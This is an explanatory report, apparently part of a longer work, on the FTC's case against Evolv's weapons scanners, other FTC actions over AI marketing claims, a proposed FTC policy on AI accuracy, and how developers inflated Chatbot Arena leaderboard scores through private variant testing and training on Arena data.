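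Device review might not have caught the problem, since a reviewer could have accepted billing codes as labels. But before hundreds of hospitals relied on the alert, Epic would have had to defend its labels and cut-off times to someone who could refuse approval. Epic would also have had to report serious failures. The FDA now exempts software that a clinician has time to check but regulates urgent alarms, which is a sensible division. Patients would benefit more if the agency applied it to the alerts already in use.

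## Evolv's weapons scanners and the law against false claims

No US agency has to approve a weapons scanner before a school buys it. If the seller exaggerates what the scanner detects, the main federal remedy is a general law against deceptive claims, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces after the sale. In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, of making false claims about its scanners, which were then in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

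### What the scanner does and what Evolv promised

People walk through the Evolv Express scanner without stopping. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, now chairs the agency. Software compares the readings with stored "signatures" of weapons. When it finds a likely match, the system takes a photo and draws a red box around the suspicious spot, and a guard searches there, according to Business Insider.

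An ordinary metal detector reacts to any metal, so people usually have to empty their pockets first. Evolv said its software could tell a gun from a phone, which would let everyone keep walking. Its chief executive at the time, Peter George, said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". At an investor conference in June 2022, someone asked George whether Evolv would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, where the gunman had started firing before he entered the building. "We won't miss it," George said of any weapon carried through the system, according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). Evolv also promised fewer false alarms than metal detectors, faster entry and labour costs 70% lower.

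Evolv insisted that Express was not a metal detector. In its complaint, quoted by the lawyer Yaron Dori, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal and harmless metal can set it off. That slightly overstates the similarity, since most people carry keys or a phone, and in some settings the scanner lets nearly all of them through, which a plain metal detector would not do. But the scanner sorts metal objects imperfectly, and Evolv had advertised much more than that.

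The company had financial incentives to promise a lot. It had been publicly traded since 2021, so investors heard the same claims as customers. Its contracts typically ran for several years and cost about five times as much as metal detectors, according to the digital rights group EFF. Schools often paid for them with outside funding. New York State reimbursed Utica's school district for 93 cents of every dollar, the district's acting superintendent told The Intercept.

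### Who had tested it

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express in 2021 and gave it 2.84 points out of 3 in a public report. In a private report, NCS4 gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives because it had missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. IPVM, a publication that researches security equipment, obtained the private report through a freedom of information request. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes both reports.

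That is ten misses, and with so few trials the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. An average may also mislead, because Conor Healy of IPVM said the scanner never detected certain kinds of knife, so a student who carried one would have got through every time. NCS4 recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

Emails that IPVM obtained show an Evolv employee using tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 said it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv advertised the result as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the FTC's complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.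 The Intercept reported that Evolv had also paid for the research.

In February 2024 Evolv also announced that a British government security agency was among the testers who had found Express highly effective. The agency does not do that kind of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Evolv then said that a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner to the agency's standards. Metrix said it had run tests but had not validated the scanner, because judging the results was outside its remit.

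Evolv defended its silence about the scanner's weaknesses on security grounds. According to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023), George wrote that public marketing had to avoid helping "bad actors", and that the company told current and prospective customers about all the scanner's limits. Evolv can reasonably keep a list of undetectable knives private, but schools can be told that the scanner misses many large knives without their shapes being published, and the security concern does not justify advertising that the scanner finds all weapons. Customers also disagree about what Evolv told them. Security directors in two districts said the company had been open with them, while Utica's superintendent said he could not find out which knives the scanner would detect.

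Evolv Express has passed one federal review, although schools do not have to require that review. The Department of Homeland Security has designated the scanner an anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, and Evolv's bag scanner received the same status in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Sellers apply voluntarily and submit evidence that their product is useful. Designation limits what a seller may owe if the product fails during a terrorist attack. It does not show buyers how often the scanner misses knives in a school.

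### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022, Utica bought Evolv's system for 13 schools at a cost of $3.7 million. That October, a law enforcement officer carrying his service revolver walked through a scanner twice at a parents' evening without setting off the alarm. The Intercept reports that Evolv told the school to raise the sensitivity to its highest level, after which the scanner identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. On October 31, a student at Proctor High School carried a knife through the scanner and repeatedly stabbed another student. The FTC describes the knife as seven inches long, while the BBC says it was more than nine.

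According to the FTC, school officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that this was double the earlier rate. The FTC's account and The Intercept's can both be right if the school had not kept the scanner at its highest setting after the incident with the revolver. The 50% is presumably the share of harmless people who set off the scanner, since it would be unusually accurate if only half of its *alarms* were false. At that rate, guards at a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

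The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors. It kept Evolv's system in the other 12 schools because it could not afford a replacement. Staff there later found three more knives, all because someone had reported them. The students said they had walked straight through the scanners.

### Why nearly all alarms are false

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because very few people carry weapons into a school. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a weapon, and the scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Using the formula for positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct,

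$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.0001}{0.90 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0018$$

so about one alarm in 556 is a weapon. In a school of 1,000 students, that means 50 false alarms every morning and a real weapon found roughly every 11 school days. Improving the sensitivity to 99% hardly helps, as one alarm in 506 would then be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to flag only about one harmless person in 11,000.

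A school can change the mix of errors through the sensitivity setting, which works like the threshold of the sepsis alert. The software in effect scores each person, and a lower threshold catches more weapons but flags more harmless people. The table shows what happens to a million people, 100 of whom have weapons, if the scores of people with and without weapons follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one setting gives the 90% and 5% above. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Evolv.

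| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Weapons missed | False alarms | Alarms per weapon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 27 | 10,000 | 139 |
| 5% | 90% | 10 | 50,000 | 556 |
| 25% | 99% | 1 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0 or 1 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The scanner finds nine more weapons in the third row than in the second, but it also raises 200,000 more false alarms, or nearly 23,000 extra searches per additional weapon. If each search takes half a minute, that is about 190 hours of guards' time for each of those weapons. A school might accept that to find a gun but not to find a pocket knife. The real choice is probably worse than the table suggests, because some knives are hard to distinguish from harmless metal, and lowering the threshold to catch them mostly adds false alarms. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, it warned that some would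 still get through, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to use conveyor belts and other ways of diverting harmless items by hand.

A better model could reduce both kinds of error by separating the two groups more clearly, but changing the setting cannot. In its complaint, the FTC accused Evolv of implying, without adequate evidence, that customers could have both tight security and easy entry.

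### What happened in use

Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, based on records from Dorchester County, Maryland. Of those alerts, 123 were for weapons, so the false-alarm rate was about 23% and one alert in 272 was correct. Weapons were more common than in the example, with at least one per 1,183 scans, but the false-alarm rate was also much higher. The figures leave out any weapons that the scanner missed.

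New York City tested the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. Two months after the trial ended, the police had still not released the results. After City & State (2024) wrote about the delay, they issued a short statement reporting 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the false alarms as 4.29% of scans and notes that the police did not say how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused a search. The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure".

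However, finding no guns is weak evidence against the scanner. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had a 76% chance of finding none in so few scans, and anyone with a gun could have used another entrance. If the scanner flagged all 12 knives, about one alarm in 11 was correct, a far higher share than in Dorchester County. The trial is stronger evidence that this kind of screening isn't worth its cost. With about 92 scans a day across the system, it couldn't test whether the scanners would handle a rush-hour crowd.

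False alarms also change how guards behave, since a guard who has searched hundreds of harmless bags is likely to search the next one less carefully. At a school district in Hemet, California, false alarms slowed entry so much that many students went back through the scanner two or three times. An Evolv customer manager advised staff to avoid these repeat scans where possible, writing that they needed only to "clear the threat(s) and not figure out what alarmed the system". In Pittsburgh, according to Cera and Koppelman, a scanner flagged a student's gun and the school still failed to confiscate it.

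Many schools are still satisfied with the scanners. Cera and Koppelman interviewed security directors who praised them, including one in Madera, California, who said he had police officers test them with "every weapon imaginable". Their publisher's investment affiliate held Evolv stock when the article appeared, but the article also reports the scanners' failures, and the schools' statements are public. In November 2026 an Evolv scanner detected a student's gun at a Texas high school, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026).

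The statistics schools cite are harder to interpret. Weapons incidents fell by 71% during a pilot in Alexandria, Virginia. In nearby Prince William County, schools found no guns in the first year, and other weapons fell by 72%. Students who believe a scanner works may leave their weapons at home, even if it is inaccurate. But a scanner that misses knives also reduces the number of knives a school finds. To distinguish deterrence from missed weapons, a school would need regular tests with hidden weapons, or random searches of students who did not set off an alarm.

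### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The ban on unfair practices covers harmful conduct even if the company has made no false claim. For deception, the FTC has used the same three-part test since 1983, and Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, quotes its main terms.

1. *A representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.* A claim can be explicit or implied, and a half-truth counts. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that it succeeded. Publishing a good score from a test while leaving out the bad ones can therefore be deceptive even if the published score is correct.
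2. *A customer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.* If the company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Schools count as customers, and a school administrator need not know how electromagnetic sensors work. But no reasonable customer takes vague praise such as "the best in security" as a fact.
3. *Materiality.* The claim must be likely to affect the customer's decision. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, as are claims about safety, cost or whether a product works. A school deciding on a weapons scanner plainly cares whether it finds weapons.

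A seller must also have evidence before making an objective claim. Since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC has held that such a claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. A seller who guesses has therefore deceived customers even if the guess is right. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the seller must have those tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Under these factors, the seller of a weapons scanner needs strong evidence, because a missed knife can kill someone and walking a few hundred knives through a scanner costs little.

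This duty makes cases easier to bring because the FTC doesn't have to measure a product's true accuracy. It can ask for the tests the seller relied on and check whether they support the claim. But the law sets no minimum level of performance, so a company may sell a scanner that misses half of all knives if it is honest about it.

### The order against Evolv

Evolv settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid no fine. A federal court entered the settlement as an order on December 5, 2024. The terms are in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

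Evolv may not make misleading claims about how well its products detect weapons or ignore harmless items, or about false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI. To make any claim on these subjects, it must already have "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests or studies done objectively by qualified people using methods accepted in their profession. Evolv can still advertise any result it can prove, so EFF misread the restriction when it listed these as subjects the company could no longer talk about at all.

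The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts without owing future payments. Schools qualified if they had signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days beforehand, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after they began using the system. Presumably these schools were excluded because they had seen the product for themselves. A school can learn from a pilot how many false alarms to expect, but it won't learn about missed weapons unless someone tests for them. Utica bought its system in March 2022, so if it signed its contract then, it was just too early to qualify.

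All five commissioners voted to bring the case, but two disagreed about the right to cancel. The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction against a continuing or imminent violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this section does not allow the FTC to recover money for past violations. Ferguson supported the settlement in full but thought the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. He argued that Evolv was still enforcing contracts it had won through false claims, so an order to stop was an injunction against future conduct. A traditional cancellation would also have returned the schools' earlier payments, which this order did not do.

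*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the complaint but objects to this part of the order. Holyoak argued that it rewrote contracts that had no right of cancellation and saved schools money they owed, which amounted to a refund. She wrote that Ferguson's reasoning would let the FTC use an injunction to undo a car buyer's extended warranty because the dealer had lied about it. Ferguson has the stronger argument about the wording, since the order applies only to the future. But even under his reading, schools get no refund for the years in which they relied on the scanner.

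Evolv's co-founder Michael Ellenbogen, then its interim chief executive, said the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of the technology. This is only partly true. The FTC did not call the scanner worthless, but it alleged in its complaint that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Ellenbogen also told Cera and Koppelman that customers had "validated its performance at scale".

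Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts and that the five cancellations cost it about $445,000 in annual revenue. Some schools clearly liked the product, but others may have stayed because leaving would have meant paying for a replacement and explaining the original purchase to parents. Keeping a contract is also weak evidence that the scanners are accurate, since a school rarely learns about the weapons they miss. The company kept growing after the case, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

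### Other cases about AI claims

The FTC has applied the same test to several other AI companies. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it described as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that compares such software, and none ranked in the top 100 in the agency's tests. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them.

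Workado advertised that its tool could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than guessing if half the texts are by AI. The model was trained to classify academic writing, but Workado sold the tool for blog posts and other everyday text. The duty to have evidence for advertising claims here serves partly as a requirement for external validation, because a test supports a claim only if it covers the material that customers will use.

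DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its work. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to warn past subscribers and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The FTC needed no new theory about AI for its cases against DoNotPay and Workado, because each company had advertised a level of performance and the FTC asked for the tests behind it.

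Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews from a few words of input, and some subscribers generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that offering the feature was unfair, but it did not allege that Rytr had lied about its product. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. The order became final in December 2024. A year later the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, withdrew it, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

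There is a reasonable case for the withdrawal, since people can also use a review-writing tool to draft honest reviews. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for people to mass-produce detailed reviews without supplying the details, and the FTC gave up a way to act against this at the source. It continued to pursue companies for their own claims. Its August 2026 orders in the Cox Media Group case concern "Active Listening", a marketing service that the company told advertisers used AI to target people based on conversations near their devices. Such a pitch is troubling whether or not it is true, because the service either eavesdrops on people or fails to give advertisers what they paid for.

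### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed applying the deception law to developers who make a model less accurate on purpose. Earlier cases had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC acted under an executive order that told it to explain how Section 5 applies when AI developers alter a model's output because of state law.

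The FTC reasons that customers assume AI systems are designed to give accurate answers because companies market them as helpful. If a developer secretly steers the answers towards another goal, those customers are likely to be misled. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning even to a developer that is trying to obey a state law, and names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. A company may be able to avoid the problem by telling customers what its model is designed to do.

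Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, wrong output that results from a model's technical limits does not by itself violate Section 5, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*. The FTC's example of a violation is a company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer while marketing the model as giving the best possible answer.

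Part of this is sound, since the ordinary deception test would apply to a shopping assistant that promised each customer the best product but secretly favoured companies that paid for placement. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions.

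Critics say the FTC reads too much into a general promise of helpfulness. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) points out that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that it ignores Supreme Court decisions protecting the editorial choices of companies in new media. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) say that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

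ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the proposal misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The objection is serious because developers train chatbots to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests and to answer in a certain style, so there is no neutral version of the model for later changes to distort. Many questions also have no single correct answer that the FTC could compare with a chatbot's. A tester can't check whether a chatbot is "helpful" the way one could check Workado's 98% figure.

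In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center raises a different objection, that the FTC's proposal wrongly treats attempts to address bias as making a system less accurate. The IntelliVision case supports this, because a face matcher that makes more mistakes with one group can become both fairer and more accurate if its developer fixes the problem. Fairness and accuracy can conflict in other systems, for example if a lender adjusts scores so that approval rates match across groups, but whether that misleads anyone depends on what the lender has told its customers.

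Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, 2026. The official record still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not bind courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but advises companies to review their AI tools and disclosures now. A company facing a conflict between Colorado and the FTC could change its product long before any court decides who is right.

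### What this law can reach

The FTC can enforce the deception law without explaining how a model works. The law is best suited to claims that contain a number or an absolute, such as "98% accurate" or "all weapons". But the FTC usually acts late. It brought its case against Evolv about two years after the stabbing in Utica and more than two years after NCS4 had recorded the missed knives. By then, hundreds of schools had signed contracts.

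A vendor can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing its product. Evolv's website advertised "Weapons-Free Zones" until October 2022, then "Safe Zones" and later "Safer Zones". The first slogan is close to a factual claim that the FTC could test, but "Safer Zones" is so vague that almost any scanner would satisfy it.

A vendor can break the law against false claims even if it says little about its product. The FTC has long held that offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose, and the Evolv order covers claims made through a product's name. A company that sells a "weapons detection system" is therefore claiming that it detects weapons. But it is much harder to settle how many weapons a scanner must detect to be reasonably fit than whether it detects all of them, and the FTC has limited staff to argue such cases. The law also protects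 the school, as the customer, more directly than the students, who didn't choose the scanner and may not have seen the advertising.

Before signing a contract, schools could make more use of vendors' duty to have evidence for their claims. A vendor that advertises a detection rate must already have tests that support it, so a school can ask to see them in confidence, including the results for each type of weapon and the false-alarm rate at the same setting. If the vendor refuses, the school can buy metal detectors instead.

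## Chatbot Arena: how companies selected their best scores

Evolv advertised its scanner's good test score and kept quiet about a bad one. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, allowed developers to do something similar: test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The site began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and now belongs to a company called Arena. Its main ranking measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe to release. Developers judge that with their own tests.

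### How votes become a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's founding paper, describes a site where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. The site calls each contest a battle. Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating $R$ and assumes that the result of a battle depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

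$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Arena then uses a version of logistic regression to find the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of their battles, while a model rated 20 points above should win only 53%. Arena can compare two models that haven't battled each other, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

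*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports a comparison of several ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry, the method Arena uses, was accurate only if comparisons were spread evenly across models. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena tries to correct for this by giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, and it improved the weighting in July 2025.

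### What a high place is worth

Investors now judge billions of dollars of spending partly by Chatbot Arena scores, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, where a high ranking serves as advertising that appears to come from the public.

Arena also sells developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Some of Arena's customers are therefore the developers it ranks. This gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that its biggest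 customers would dislike, although it doesn't mean that they can buy votes.

### The Llama 4 score

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. Meta's launch text, reproduced by Willison, advertised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio with an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on the leaderboard. The score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

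Testers soon noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. The operators published more than 2,000 battles involving the leaderboard version, which gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the operators tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, a reply that heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* describes as somewhat evasive.

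Meta had used the word "experimental", and the score was real. But in the launch text, Meta combined the cost of one model with the score of another, and nobody could download a model with both.

Maverick's 32nd place may also be a poor guide to its quality. The Decoder pointed out that the differences in score were often marginal and that older models ranked above some widely used ones from Anthropic. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranks the released model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time, using an index that combines results from many tests.

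### Private tests and unequal access

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one launch. They combined several datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that developers were secretly testing, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site over three months and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

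"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the period before Llama 4 and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. The three months studied also included the launch of Llama 4, which makes Meta look more unusual than it might over a full year.

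Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and say they began investigating after noticing how rarely one of Cohere's models appeared in battles. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their figures, but when Arena replied, it did not dispute the count of 27. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January 2025. Arena also said it would "explicitly state" in future that every developer could test several variants. This suggests that the earlier policy had not made it clear, so some small developers may not have known they could.

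Developers get data from the site as well as scores. When a company runs its model on its own servers, it receives every question that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. This is a sensible way to run a chat site, but it also gives more data to the companies already ahead.

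Arena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. Most of the gap arose because the lower figure covered only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while users' questions were changing, changed the order of the whole ranking. The evidence that retirement favoured big companies is weaker. Arena had stopped showing 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source ones.

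### The best of 27 equal models

Even if every vote is honest and every score is calculated correctly, a company can get an inflated rating by choosing which score to publish. Suppose it tests $N$ equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating $R$ plus some luck, because a different group of voters would have produced a slightly different result. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the highest rating is expected to be

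$$E[\text{highest rating}] = R + c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For one variant $c_N$ is 0, for two it is 0.56, for ten 1.54 and for 27 almost exactly 2. A company that tests 27 equal variants and publishes the best score should therefore expect to exceed the true rating by two standard errors.

With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the company gains about 13 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under the 2026 rules, it gains about 22. A 22-point gain is enough to pass several close rivals, but users would hardly notice it, since a model with a 22-point lead wins 53% of battles.

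The leaderboard's margins of error don't reflect this kind of luck. Arena publishes a confidence interval for each rating and uses the intervals to calculate the best and worst rank a model could plausibly have. A 95% interval should lie entirely above the true rating only one time in 40. For the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants, it does so about half the time, because the calculation doesn't account for the other 26.

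Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena was right about the noise, but a company that is allowed to publish only its higher score benefits from it.

If the variants' true ratings also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, the best score is expected to exceed the average variant's true rating by $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. Only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is luck. The table shows the result for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

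| Spread of true ratings ($\tau$) | Lead of the best score over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 points | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 40 points | 81 | 79 | 2 |

When variants differ more in quality, a company gains more from testing many of them, and a larger share of that gain comes from a better model rather than luck. Arena argued something similar, saying that the site helps developers find their best models and that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 1097 and 1059, a gap probably too large to be luck alone.

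The researchers' most striking figure, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, came from a simulation. Elsewhere in the paper they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, because more variants should raise the best score. As Arena pointed out, the size of the gain depends on the spread of scores that the researchers chose. A 100-point gain from ten variants would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and nearly all of the gain would reflect real differences between models. Arena estimated that luck would add 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, or somewhat less if some votes are ties, so Arena's figure is credible.

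Private testing can still make a comparison unfair when the gain is real. A company with 27 attempts can publish its most popular variant, while a rival with one attempt has to guess which of its own variants voters will like. The winning variant is only better at pleasing Arena's voters, who may simply prefer its formatting. The luck in this calculation also can't plausibly explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The two versions of Maverick answered in visibly different ways.

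### The new rules

LMArena, as the site was then called, changed its rules on May 27, 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models. In September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it extended the warning, now labelled "preliminary", to every model that a developer had first tested anonymously.

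A score based only on votes cast after the company chose a variant would have no selection bias, however many variants it had tried. Adding new votes to the old ones removes only part of the bias. If 3,000 old votes are combined with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the gain from luck remains, or 8 of the 13 points.

Arena has also addressed the Llama 4 problem more directly. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score listed shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. The latest version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules.

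Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants could be tested at once, for example to three. Arena still lets developers test several variants and shares the results with them privately, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts produced a published score. In May 2025 the operators promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in the 2026 rules Arena promises only "portions" of its data.

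### When more votes do not help

A score can also be too high because the model saw the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. This is a familiar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, because many of them are on the internet, where developers collect training data. In the Chatbot Arena data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, even though Chatbot Arena was supposed to avoid this problem because users keep asking new questions.

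To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of examples. They then compared the copies with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers.

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
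|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at answering this kind of question and no better on the general exam. Arena objected that a fixed set of questions marked by an AI differs from live battles judged by people. That is a good reason not to read the researchers' headline figure of 112% as showing that Arena data doubles a model's success on the leaderboard. A judge model may also favor the style that the copies learned from the data. Even so, the experiment suggests that the data has a larger effect than luck, since by the rating formula, going from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent corresponds to a gain of about 200 points.

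Other scores mislead because the test doesn't measure what people think it measures, which researchers call poor validity. More votes make such a score more precise but don't fix this problem. Chatbot Arena's users include many software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a check of 33,000 conversations from the site that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which excluded the long documents that many businesses want a model to read. Votes also don't show whether an answer is true, because visitors often don't know the answers to the questions they ask.

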